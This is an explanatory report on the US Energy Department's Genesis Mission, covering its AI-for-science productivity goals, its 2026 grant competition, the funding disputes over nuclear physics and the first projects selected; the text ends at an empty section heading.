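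Gil has also used the phrase for slightly different things. At an Amazon Web Services event in June, he used it for agents that would connect today's supercomputers with future quantum computers, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). He was still using it in November, when Zhang (2026) interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

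### Training AI on simulations

Gil told the AEI audience that the national laboratories have some of the world's best computers for simulation. He wants to train AI on the results of those simulations so that it can predict the results of new ones. In his other interviews, Gil describes surrogate models, the fast approximations that laboratories already build, though Broadband Breakfast refers to "large language models". His usual example is fusion. He told Power Magazine that a surrogate can run thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the full simulation, so an engineer could compare reactor designs in minutes or hours.

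Those figures leave out the time it takes to build the surrogate. Suppose one simulation takes a day and training the surrogate requires 1,000 of them. An engineer with only 100 designs to compare would do better to simulate each one. For a million designs, the engineer needs the surrogate, because simulating them all would take almost three years even with 1,000 computers working in parallel.

A surrogate also reproduces the mistakes of its simulation. If the simulation underestimates how quickly heat escapes from a plasma, the surrogate will too. Gil's argument depends on simulations that scientists have already checked against experiments. Fusion is a good example for him to use because researchers have about 50 years of experimental data. A field with poor simulations would have to improve them first or train its models on real measurements, which usually cost more.

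### Agents that do the whole job

Gil also described AI agents that could research a question, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run simulations and analyse the results. "This five years ago was science fiction," he said. In *Scientific American*, he added that DOE's laboratories were already demonstrating systems that do such work in closed loops, where the results of one experiment determine the next.

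Most of the laboratories' published examples, such as Berkeley's Accelerator Assistant and PNNL's microbe-growing robots, cover only part of that loop. Agents have become much better at reasoning and writing code since Gil's talk, so the harder part is increasingly the physical work, such as preparing a sample that no robot has handled before.

Rob Neely, who leads weapons simulation and computing at Lawrence Livermore, is more cautious than Gil. In the lab's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*, Neely called the approach "a new way of doing science" that would not necessarily replace the old one. He gave the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers used AI and simulation to speed up the development and testing of possible antibodies but still had to test them.

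One of Gil's most convincing examples involves routine paperwork. Companies that want to connect a power plant to the grid must first submit an application, and grid operators told DOE that 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient. DOE's Office of Electricity is developing agents to help applicants find their mistakes before they apply, which Gil said could let the engineering studies start up to a year sooner. These agents don't make discoveries, but they reduce a kind of delay that is also common in research, where scientists must complete safety forms and apply for beam time.

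### Companies and universities

According to Broadband Breakfast, Gil thinks this speed requires access to the large AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley companies. He therefore presented DOE's agreements with those companies as a way to "mobilize the entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise". He told Power Magazine that DOE's supercomputers used to draw 30 to 50 megawatts of power, while companies now plan data centres of up to 10 gigawatts. The largest of these would draw at least 200 times as much power as DOE's machines did.

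"Only" is too strong for surrogates and other specialised models. Training the largest version of Brookhaven's particle physics model took as many GPU-hours as DOE's Lux supercomputer provides in just over an hour. The companies matter more for agents, because the best agents run on commercial language models that cost far more to train and that DOE does not own.

Universities had their own meeting with the Department of Energy on 18 February, days before the AEI talk. The department's *Genesis Summit Agenda* (2026) lists a 35-minute question-and-answer session with Gil and a panel with the presidents of Purdue, Carnegie Mellon and Stony Brook. At AEI, Gil said that universities would play a key role in teaching science and engineering students to use AI in their research. A month later he set a target of training 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's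 next for the Genesis Mission*.

Gil argues that there are more than enough hard problems to justify training more scientists, even if AI soon doubles what each one can do. He told *Scientific American* that young scientists should ignore predictions that AI will make their expertise obsolete, because deep knowledge of a subject gives even the best tools "direction, meaning and rigor". This is plausible for science as a whole, since governments and companies may well buy more research when it gets cheaper. But it will not hold for every job. Someone who spends most of the week outlining grains in microscope images has good reason to learn other skills.

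### China and people who worry about AI

Gil said at AEI that the United States needs to move quickly in its competition with China. He warned that the technology was moving "faster than people think" and that officials like him struggle to reach everyone needed to scale it up. The notes for his appearance on the podcast *Memos to the President* mention a "pace-setting competition" and the need for a technological "offset", a defence policy term for a technological advantage that makes up for a rival's advantage in numbers.

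AI could make each research dollar go further in China as well as in the United States. It would widen an American lead only if American scientists adopted it faster, used it better or had more money for research. Navin Girishankar of CSIS doubts the last of these. In Axios's *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he says that stronger scientific leadership is hard to reconcile with a "four-decade-long reduction in public spend on R&D".

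Gil acknowledged that many people in the AI community worry about the risks of scaling up AI so fast. He expects to win them over by showing that AI can advance fusion or quantum computing, and he has particular faith in young scientists who grow up with AI. He said he thinks "we have to have an approach where everybody's invited."

This does not really answer the worry. Most people who fear advanced AI already believe it will be powerful, and a fusion breakthrough would only confirm that. They want to know whether people can control such systems and keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. ModCon's safety tests and the separate handling of nuclear weapons data address those questions more directly than a fusion breakthrough would.

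Gil's argument works better as a reply to public dislike of AI. In June he said that the industry had "not done a wonderful job telling the AI story" and that people should ask what problems they want to solve with AI. He had made the same point to Brookhaven's staff in February, saying, according to Zhang, "Ultimately, we're doing this not because we're AI lovers." He called AI a tool for doing better science.

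### From a hundredfold to a doubling

Broadband Breakfast paraphrases the hundredfold claim and does not quote it, so Gil may have meant particular tasks and not research as a whole. Some tasks do speed up that much. Brookhaven is building Grid FM, an AI model that Gil says can calculate power flows 100 times faster than usual. He told Power Magazine about a study of the Texas grid with more than 1,000 places to connect something new, 4,000 possible failures and 10 patterns of daily demand. Each day has 288 five-minute steps, so the study needs about

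1,000 × 4,000 × 10 × 288 ≈ 11.5 billion

calculations, which Gil rounds to 10 billion. He said they would take 20 years by conventional methods and that Brookhaven's team expects to finish them in two months.

Building a power line takes much more than calculation, however. Somebody has to agree a route, get permits and put up the towers. The effect of speeding up one part of a job follows Amdahl's law, named after an IBM engineer who made the argument about computers in 1967:

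overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Take a project that lasts 100 weeks, 50 of them spent on simulation. If AI makes the simulation 100 times faster, it takes half a week, and the whole project takes 50.5 weeks. The overall speed-up is 100/50.5, or 1.98.

The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

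| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 |

In most of the table, the share of the project that AI helps with matters much more than the speed of the tool. If AI helps with half of a project, a tool that is 10,000 times faster shortens the project only slightly more than one that is 10 times faster. A tool that is 100 times faster has to cover just over half of the work to double the project's pace, while one that is three times faster has to cover three-quarters. The project as a whole would become 100 times faster only if the 100-times-faster tool covered all of the work, including the permits.

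Doubling is therefore a much more believable goal than a hundredfold gain, and it may depend as much on many modest tools as on a few spectacular ones.

Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing the same work. No planner would start a 20-year study of the Texas grid, so Grid FM makes a new kind of study possible rather than speeding up an old one. AI can also shrink the slow part of a project by helping people choose better experiments, as it did in PNNL and Microsoft's search for a battery material. If better choices let a team do a quarter as many experiments, the team spends less time on them even though no single experiment gets faster.

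On the other hand, the parts of research that AI speeds up most often take up a small share of the total time. Suppose a new medicine takes four years of laboratory work and then eight years of human trials and regulatory review. Making the laboratory work 100 times faster would cut the total from 12 years to just over eight, a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

Gil applies the doubling goal to all American research and development, which costs about $1 trillion a year. Companies carry out two-thirds of it, while DOE's contractor-run laboratories spend about $21 billion, or 2% of the total. If the laboratories doubled their output and nobody else changed, the country's research output would rise by about 2%. Gil therefore needs companies and universities to copy what works at the laboratories or find their own ways of using AI.

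### What scientists say about AI so far

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, came out in September. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does the same work in 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2. To double their output, the scientists would have to save 20 hours a week and use those hours as productively as the rest. A speed-up of 1.2 is still large for tools this new, and it may have risen since the survey because AI is improving quickly.

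These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can be bad at judging how much time a tool saves. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI coding tools are far better now, but the experiment is a good reason to time people's work as well as ask them about it. Google also sells AI tools, though the study included a result less flattering to them.

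About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking, as Amdahl's law would predict. For example, a group that used to come up with ten good ideas a month and test all ten might have 20 ideas with AI, but only enough equipment to test 12. Its output would rise by 20%, and its backlog would grow by eight ideas every month. More computing power would make the backlog grow faster unless it also helped the group reject weak ideas. A second robot or extra beam time would help more.

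### How to measure a doubling

Productivity is output divided by input, so doing research faster does not raise productivity by the same amount. Suppose a laboratory has $100 million and each project costs $10 million, half for people's time and half for equipment and materials. If AI halves the time people need, a project costs $7.5 million and the laboratory can afford 13 projects instead of ten. If each project also uses $1 million of computing, the laboratory can afford fewer than 12, so its productivity rises by less than 20% even though people are working twice as fast.

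Measuring the output is harder. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, asked Wright at a House hearing how DOE would know that research productivity had doubled. Zhang (2026), in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*, reports that Wright suggested looking at how fast companies discover drugs, or getting "the equivalent of $2 trillion a year of research advancement" for $1 trillion. The second answer compares output with spending, as a productivity measure should, but DOE would need a way to value research advancement, and Wright did not offer one.

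Counting scientific papers would be an easy but misleading way to measure the mission's progress. In January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so by this measure they had already passed the mission's goal. But the scientists who chose to use AI may have been more productive to begin with. The range of topics that scientists studied also narrowed by almost 5% as AI spread, perhaps because AI works best where data are already plentiful.

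Economists use a more demanding measure, the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers it takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that American research productivity, measured this way, falls by half about every 13 years. If that continued, it would drop to about 59% of its present level in a decade, and AI would have to raise it by a factor of 3.4 to reach double today's level. Discoveries can take decades to affect the economy, however, so DOE could not learn much from this measure before 2035.

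Gil's proposals have changed. DOE was still working out its measures at the time of the December 2025 House hearing, according to FedScoop. The table shows what he and Wright have suggested since the AEI talk. The AlphaFold goal comes from the Power Magazine interview.

| Proposed sign of success | Deadline | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers that are not prone to errors | 2028 | Depends mostly on hardware |
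| Commercially viable fusion power plants | 2030s | AI is only one of many causes |
| 100,000 trained scientists and engineers | Within a decade | Counts people, not discoveries |
| 50 to 100 results comparable to AlphaFold | Three to five years | Someone has to decide what is comparable |
| Advanced AI models that are good at science | – | Measures the tool |
| Faster drug discovery | – | Covers one field |
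| $2 trillion of research for $1 trillion | – | Nobody has defined the unit |

The AlphaFold goal is the most ambitious. It requires 10 to 33 results a year, each comparable to work that earned its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. Gil points out that AlphaFold increased the number of protein structures from about 200,000 to 200 million within a few years. But the new structures are predictions of varying reliability, and the number of medicines discovered has not grown in proportion. Few fields have a dataset like the Protein Data Bank, so 50 comparable results by 2031 seem unlikely unless Gil means something smaller by "comparable".

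The official goal also mentions "impact", which means somebody has to use the discoveries. *The Big Ideas Podcast* (2026), from the energy think tank EFI Foundation, argues that the mission speeds up discovery but "largely stops there", and that DOE should also use AI to help new energy technology reach the market. This criticism is a little unfair, because several of the challenges concern manufacturing and construction, but it is true that a better battery material has no impact until it is used outside the laboratory.

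CSIS called the doubling goal "audacious". DOE probably cannot measure the productivity of all American research with one number, but it could measure its own projects well. It could record how long a set of common tasks takes before a team adopts AI, as Idaho National Laboratory has promised to do for nuclear design, and then count verified results per dollar, including the cost of computing. It could also compare teams that narrowly won a mission grant with teams that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be mostly similar otherwise, so a lasting difference in their results would be good evidence that the mission's support had made the winners more productive.

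## The call for proposals and the dispute over who pays for it

DOE opened the main competition for Genesis Mission grants on 17 March 2026, offering $293.76 million to teams that would apply AI to the mission's challenges. In June, Gil told Axios that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call. Most of the money came from existing research budgets, and some physicists feared that the new grants would replace their existing ones.

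### Who could apply

Six DOE offices ran the call together: the Office of Science and the offices for nuclear energy, nuclear cleanup, electricity, critical minerals, and hydrocarbons and geothermal energy. DOE's webinar slides for applicants list 21 topics and 99 narrower focus areas, and each team had to choose one main topic and focus area.

Seventeen of the topics came directly from the 26 challenges. DOE left out the challenge on buildings and the eight on national security, which the NNSA is handling separately. The other four topics covered needs of the shared platform, such as rewriting older scientific programs for modern supercomputers and building AI that can reason about science.

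American universities, companies, non-profits and DOE laboratories could lead a team. Foreign institutions and other federal agencies could join one but not lead it. The call did not require project leaders to be US citizens, but it did require them to have a permanent position at their institution, which ruled out most postdoctoral researchers. Each person could lead only one application, and each institution could lead only one per focus area, but both could join any number of other teams.

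Companies had to pay at least 20% of their own research costs, or half the cost of any demonstration project. DOE also expected companies to receive no more than about 20% of an award's budget. In a $750,000 project, all the companies together would receive at most about $150,000, so most of the public money would go to laboratories and universities.

DOE paid for the awards through "other transaction" agreements, a kind of contract exempt from many of the usual rules for federal grants. It offered a standard, non-negotiable version to teams that wanted to start quickly. The laboratories received their share through their existing contracts.

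A grant did not come with supercomputer time. DOE asked applicants how much computing they needed, but planned to allocate it after choosing the winners and warned that demand would exceed supply. A delay could be a serious problem for a nine-month project, because a two-month wait for a machine would use up more than a fifth of its time.

### The two phases

Teams could start with a small Phase I award or apply directly for a large Phase II award.

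| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Required partners | At least two of these groups: DOE laboratories, companies, universities and non-profits | At least one DOE laboratory and one company |
| Scope | One focus area | One main focus area, with others allowed |
| Purpose | Test whether AI improves a piece of research | Develop an approach that has passed such a test |
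| Deadline in 2026 | 1 May | 19 May, or 17 December for teams that won Phase I awards in 2026 |

A Phase II award is at least eight times as large as a Phase I award, partly because it lasts four times as long. DOE intended Phase II teams to spend three to five times as much per year as Phase I teams. It "strongly encouraged" Phase II teams to include a university or non-profit but did not require it.

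The $293.76 million would have paid for 391 of the largest Phase I awards or 19 of the largest Phase II awards. Five thousand Phase I projects would have cost at least $2.5 billion, more than eight times the money available. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the mission's first year. If nearly all of them came from this call, about 6% of proposals succeeded.

DOE opened the competition before it had finished the instructions for Phase II. It amended the call three times in April (Department of Energy, 2026) and moved the first deadline from 28 April to 1 May, according to its page for the call. Large teams had about four weeks between the last amendment and their own deadline, which is little time for several institutions to agree on a three-year plan, especially if they had not worked together before.

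### Measuring an "AI advantage"

DOE wants a Phase I team to demonstrate a complete research workflow that uses AI, not just build an AI tool, and to measure whether the workflow has what DOE calls an "AI advantage". The result has to suggest that a larger project could transform the research. After six months, or nine if the team asks for an extension, DOE decides whether the team can advance to Phase II. Teams that applied directly for Phase II had to have already met the same goals.

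This is a sensible way to spend public money, because a failed idea costs less than $1 million instead of up to $15 million. It also resembles Gil's scaling test, but an AI advantage is broader, because a model could save scientists a lot of time without improving much as its data grow.

The slides do not set a minimum advantage or a standard way to measure it, and the choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose a group usually makes 50 samples to find a useful alloy, at $2,000 each. With AI it needs only 20 samples but spends another $25,000 on computing and staff time. (These numbers are invented.)

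| | Without AI | With AI | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 50 | 20 | 2.5 times |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $65,000 | 1.5 times |

Either measure could be reported honestly, but the first makes the AI look much better. The group might also have been lucky, and nine months may be too short to repeat the search often enough to find out. The team measuring the advantage also wants the larger grant, so it has a reason to prefer the more flattering figure. DOE could reduce this problem by asking every team to follow Idaho National Laboratory's rule of recording a baseline first.

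The schedule makes the test harder. DOE announced the first Phase I winners on 22 July and set 17 December as the deadline for their Phase II applications. Even a team that started work on the day of the announcement would have less than five months of results by then, and DOE's decision is due after six months. However, DOE said the December date could change depending on when the awards started.

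Teams that missed out may get another chance. DOE planned a second competition for both phases in fiscal year 2027, with updated topics.

### Where the money came from

The call had no appropriation of its own. In the talk *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*, Stephenson (2026), a DOE research director, said DOE would pay for the awards from "prior and current fiscal year funds", meaning money Congress had already provided.

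DOE does not seem to have published a full breakdown of the funding sources. The best public account is IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, which covers both this call and the $320 million that DOE awarded in December 2025. According to IFP, most of the money came from DOE's regular annual budget or from the laboratories' discretionary funds, the small share of its budget that each laboratory can spend on research it chooses. Brookhaven used its discretionary funds to start its particle physics model.

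The rest came from the budget law of July 2025, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and another $115 million for the NNSA. The call cites that law's section on AI models as one of its legal bases. Zhang reported that the civilian money was mainly for cleaning and preparing scientific data.

The December awards and the March call add up to about $614 million. Even if all $150 million of the new civilian money went to them, it would cover only 24% of the total, so at least three-quarters had to come from regular budgets and laboratory funds.

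The Office of Science probably provided much of that. It took part in all 21 topics and was the only office involved in seven of them. Its budget grew by only about 2%, from $8.24 billion in 2025 to $8.4 billion in 2026, so it had little room to fund a large new programme without cutting spending elsewhere.

Using existing budgets can take money away from other scientists, as when an office puts money into the AI competition that it would otherwise have used to renew a grant. But if DOE's computing office was already paying a team to build AI models, calling the work part of the Genesis Mission only changes its label. Without a breakdown, nobody outside DOE can tell how much of the money falls into each category.

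Physicists were worried about a 10% figure. Granted AI (2026), a company that sells grant-writing software, wrote that the mission was expected to take that share from each Office of Science programme. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a vendor's blog and describes an expectation rather than a completed transfer. The figure also doesn't fit the size of the call, because 10% of the whole Office of Science budget would be $840 million, nearly three times what the call offered. The 10% may have applied to only part of each programme's budget, most of the money may have been for other parts of the mission, or the figure may have been wrong.

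### Why nuclear physicists were worried

In nuclear physics, for example, a 10% transfer could do far more than 10% damage. DOE pays for more than 95% of American research in the field, so a group that loses its DOE grant has few other places to go. Stephenson gave the programme's 2026 budget as $866 million, with this estimated breakdown:

| Use | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running accelerators and other facilities | 481 | 56% |
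| Research | 210 | 24% |
| Construction and equipment projects | 175 | 20% |

Facilities are hard to cut quickly because they need trained staff, electricity and maintenance even when they run for fewer hours. Delaying a construction project usually makes it more expensive. Research grants are the easiest to cut because DOE can decline to renew them when they expire.

Closing Brookhaven's collider in February 2026 did not free all the money spent on running it. DOE still pays for users to analyse the data and keeps some of the machinery running to make isotopes and test microelectronics. It is also building a successor at Brookhaven, the Electron-Ion Collider, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion.

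Granted AI put the money for research grants at about $196 million, after an 18% cut from the year before. That is close to Stephenson's figure for research. The cut implies that grants lost about $43 million before any money went to the mission. About a third of the grants were due to expire during the fiscal year.

If the expiring grants were of average size, renewing them all would cost about $65 million. The other $131 million would be committed to grants still running. The effect of a 10% transfer would then depend on which parts of the programme it came from.

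| How the programme finds the 10% | Taken from grants | Left for renewals |
|---|---|---|
| All of it from grants | $87 million | Nothing |
| Half from grants | $43 million | $22 million |
| Each part gives up 10% | $20 million | $46 million |

If DOE protected its facilities and construction projects, the transfer would use up all the money for renewals and take another $21 million from grants that were still running. In that case, the physicists' fear of having nothing left was reasonable. If every part of the programme contributed equally, DOE could still renew about 70% of the expiring grants by value.

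The programme supports more than 1,400 PhD scientists and 720 graduate students. Even a short gap in funding can do lasting harm to a research group, because its students and postdocs may leave before the next competition. According to Granted AI's *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, nearly 5,000 scientists joined DOE's webinar about the call on 26 March, and many were worried about grants expiring without a replacement.

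Some of the money could return to nuclear physicists through the mission. Stephenson named two of the challenges as targets for the field, one on particle accelerators and one on combining data from different areas of physics. She called the mission a "unique opportunity" to remove bottlenecks and combine separate kinds of data. But a theorist whose work does not use AI would have to change subject to benefit, and a nine-month award is too short to support a student through a doctorate.

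It is unclear how many grants DOE eventually renewed. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the department should now be able to give the number.

### Merging nuclear and high energy physics

In the same month as the call, DOE announced it would combine its nuclear physics and high energy physics programmes. Nuclear physicists study the particles inside atomic nuclei and how they hold together. High energy physicists look for the most basic particles and forces, often with larger accelerators. AIP called the merger one of the biggest changes in a reorganisation of the Office of Science, and said DOE had shared few details publicly.

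The new Office of High Energy and Nuclear Physics has separate divisions for research, for accelerators and technology, and for facilities and construction. In May, Rameika was leading both programmes, the nuclear one as acting head, and each still had its own staff chart. The same reorganisation kept fusion research in the Office of Science instead of moving it to the new Office of Fusion.

There are good scientific reasons to bring the two fields closer. They use similar accelerators and detectors, the mission's physics challenge needs data from both, and Brookhaven's foundation model serves both. A single office could also pay for one set of AI tools instead of two.

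The two programmes are not equal partners, however.

| 2026 budget, $ million | High energy physics | Nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 431 | 210 |
| Running facilities | 392 | 481 |
| Projects | 412 | 175 |
| Total | 1,235 | 866 |

The high energy physics and nuclear physics programmes together have $2.1 billion, about a quarter of the Office of Science's budget. High energy physics has twice as much research money as nuclear physics, so nuclear physicists could struggle to protect their share if DOE later combined the two budgets. For 2026, though, each programme still had its own budget, and the merger did not by itself move money between them. The high cost of facilities and the earlier cut had caused the shortage of grants before the merger.

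### The critics and the administration

Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, welcomed the mission at Gil's hearing in December 2025, three months before the call, but said it was "very important to acknowledge the severity" of the administration's cuts to DOE. She objected that the department would struggle to speed up science while it was losing grants and scientists.

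Ross was right that the administration wanted to cut the Office of Science's budget, but the proposed cut was about twice the 7% that Ross cited. In its 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress to reduce the office's funding from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion, a cut of 13.9%. Congress did not agree, so the mission's first year did not take place under a cut of that size.

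Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quoted Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden. Ramzanali liked the call but worried that the administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55% in 2027, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That cut would be about 16 times the size of the whole Genesis call. The foundation pays for much of the university research in computer science and mathematics that AI depends on, so DOE's grants could not easily replace its funding.

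IFP supports the mission but also warned DOE against putting all its money into it. Many advances began as small investments in ideas that were not national priorities, and some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI needs. Funding only research suited to AI would deprive those fields of the measurements that could make AI useful to them later.

The administration can point out that ordinary grants for basic research continued. On 27 March, the day after the webinar, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $320 million for 217 university and industry projects in the physical sciences, including nuclear and particle physics. These awards were separate from the AI awards of the same size in December. However, the total is not enough to determine whether DOE was funding less basic research than before or how many existing groups had lost their grants.

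Gil has mainly argued that the mission needs to move quickly. At an event in Washington in April, he said that Congress had given it "fantastic support" but that staying ahead of China would take more, and that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." Urgency is a reason to start before Congress provides new money. If AI does make research much more productive, a delay of a year or two could do more harm than the loss of some grants. But urgency is a weaker reason to take the money from a small field like nuclear physics, because DOE could have spread the cost more widely.

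In an interview with Zhang published on 20 November 2026, Gil rejected the charge that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. DOE could settle most of the dispute by publishing how much money each programme gave to the mission, how many of its grants expired, and how many it renewed.

### The 2027 budget

More money from Congress would ease the conflict, because DOE could pay for AI without taking money from other programmes. Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $1.2 billion for the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the Genesis Mission and build AI supercomputers, but no separate line for the mission itself. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, describes this office as having an entirely new mission, whereas several of DOE's other new offices took over existing programmes.

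The same request would cut the nuclear physics programme by $75 million, to $791 million. Research would account for $62 million of the cut and lose about 30% of its funding, while facilities would run at about 90% of their normal level and the Electron-Ion Collider would receive $200 million. The loss to research is almost as much as it would cost to renew a third of the grants. Nuclear physicists could therefore fear again in 2027 that there will be no money for renewals, even if the mission takes none from the programme.

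The House appropriations subcommittee for energy left the AI office out of the bill it sent forward. By early July, the full House had not debated the bill and the Senate was still deciding. If Congress refused to fund the office, the mission would not end, but DOE would again have to find the money in its existing budget, and new government supercomputers would be the hardest part to pay for that way.

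Congress then ran short of time. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) noted that the fiscal year would end on 30 September and that both chambers would be away for much of the summer. AIP later reported that spending decisions would wait until the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. When these decisions are late, agencies usually operate under short-term laws that continue the previous year's spending and do not let them start new programmes. Such a law would temporarily protect nuclear physics from the proposed cut, but it would also keep DOE from getting the $1.2 billion.

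The delay also affects teams that have already won. DOE's estimates for Phase II awards depend on money for later years that Congress has not yet provided, so a three-year project could lose funding after its first year even if its results are good.

Other agencies could soon contribute more money to the mission than DOE is offering through its own competition. At the mission's July summit, the Department of Defense said it was on track to commit more than $200 million from 2026 funds and more than $1.3 billion from 2027 funds. NASA's administrator estimated that the agency would add more than $100 million over the next few years. These pledges make the mission less dependent on the Office of Science. But the Defense Department will presumably spend its money on its own priorities, so little of it is likely to help, for example, a university group studying proton structure.

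### Writing the mission into law

Gil also wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law that makes the mission permanent. In June he said he was having "very active discussions" with members of both chambers. A law would be harder for a later president to undo than an executive order. It could also settle questions the order left open, such as how to measure research productivity and what DOE must report publicly.

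Such a law might not provide any money. Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, often at less than the authorised level. Nuclear physicists would benefit more from a clause that limits how much money DOE can move out of existing research programmes.

Both parties have supported AI at the national laboratories, which improves the chances of a law. The Biden administration proposed a similar programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, but it never got beyond planning. IFP recommends that Congress first require clear goals, measurable results and a spending plan, and then increase DOE's budget if the department provides them. That order also makes sense for the mission's critics, because a spending plan would have to show which programmes are paying for the mission.

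In July the House passed a defence bill, by 216 votes to 212, with an amendment that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of DOE's laboratories. The Senate still had to consider the bill. DOE's call allowed non-citizens to lead projects, so if the amendment became law, some scientists could hold a Genesis grant but be unable to enter a partner laboratory where the work takes place.

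## The projects selected and the results by late 2026

DOE announced the first winners of its competition on 22 July 2026, at a summit in Washington where it also showed the Genesis Mission Platform to the public. It selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Sixteen of the 17 laboratories take part.

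Universities lead 60% of the projects, although the programme began at the national laboratories. Companies are the largest group among the 342 participating institutions, with 157, but they lead only 7% of the projects, perhaps because DOE expected them to receive no more than about a fifth of an award's budget.

Nearly all the July awards are small. Agarwal's *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science* cites a report in *Science* that all but one are Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000. DOE put more than $250 million into the July round, including $60 million for the largest award, which would leave an average of about $690,000 for each of the other 277 teams. The selections were not yet contracts, and DOE could still cancel any of them during negotiations.

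The subjects vary widely. At Carnegie Mellon, Herman Herman's team wants autonomous laboratories with different equipment to work together. A Northwestern team is looking for materials that separate lithium isotopes. Fusion plants need lithium-6 to breed their fuel, and it makes up less than 8% of natural lithium. At Utah, Steven Krueger's group combines cloud-chamber measurements with simulations to study how clouds produce rain.

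Berkeley Lab's *Genesis Mission Projects* describes a digital twin for the superconducting magnets of fusion reactors. These magnets carry current without resistance as long as they stay cold. If one spot warms up, it starts to resist the current, which heats it further and can destroy the magnet. The twin would estimate that risk in real time.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, 2026) reported 12 Phase I awards. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects between them, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Together with PNNL's 16, that is a third of all laboratory-led projects.

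### The $60 million nuclear project

The one large award in July gave $60 million, four times the usual Phase II maximum, to a three-year nuclear energy project. This is presumably PROMETHEUS, the Idaho-led project for the nuclear energy challenge. DOE wants the project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more safely and to cut their operating costs.

A project like this could easily repay its cost even if it fell far short of its goal. American reactors have a combined capacity of about 97 gigawatts and cost roughly $200 million per gigawatt to run each year, or about $19 billion in total. Saving 0.1% of that would cover the $60 million in a little over three years. The challenge's target is a cut of more than 50%.

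### What the $5 billion contains

On the day of the summit, the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" to the mission. It said more than 15 agencies would contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, but gave no breakdown. Agarwal, who works for the Association of American Universities, found it unclear where the money was coming from.

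The best partial account comes from AIP, which reported the dollar figures officials gave at the summit. The table also includes the National Science Foundation's promise of $100 million for datasets.

| Agency | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250 million | Mostly existing research budgets |
| Defense | Over $200 million | 2026 funds |
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | 2027 funds, which Congress had not yet approved |
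| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for the next few years |
| National Science Foundation | $100 million | – |

These amounts add up to about $1.95 billion, or 39% of the total. The remaining $3 billion or so may include DOE's earlier awards, its supercomputers, and health research. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a "major initiative" in biomedical research. The agencies may also have counted the value of data and facilities they already owned. The $800 million that companies and other partners pledged on the same day is separate.

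Little of the $5 billion is clearly new. In the budget law of July 2025, four months before the mission existed, Congress gave DOE and the NNSA $265 million for AI in science. That would be about 5% of the total if the White House counted all of it. The Pentagon's $1.3 billion is the largest identified item, and it could be new money or a new label for research that the Pentagon would have funded anyway.

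A Phase I team gets at most $750,000, but the total has also caused some confusion. Skinner (2026) wrote that the 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, or an average of up to $18 million each.

The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also testified to Congress that day. Lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that the administration had held up, and he said he wasn't aware of the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The delayed grants were worth about ten times what the foundation had promised for datasets. A university could therefore win a Genesis award and still receive less federal research money than it expected.

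### The October awards

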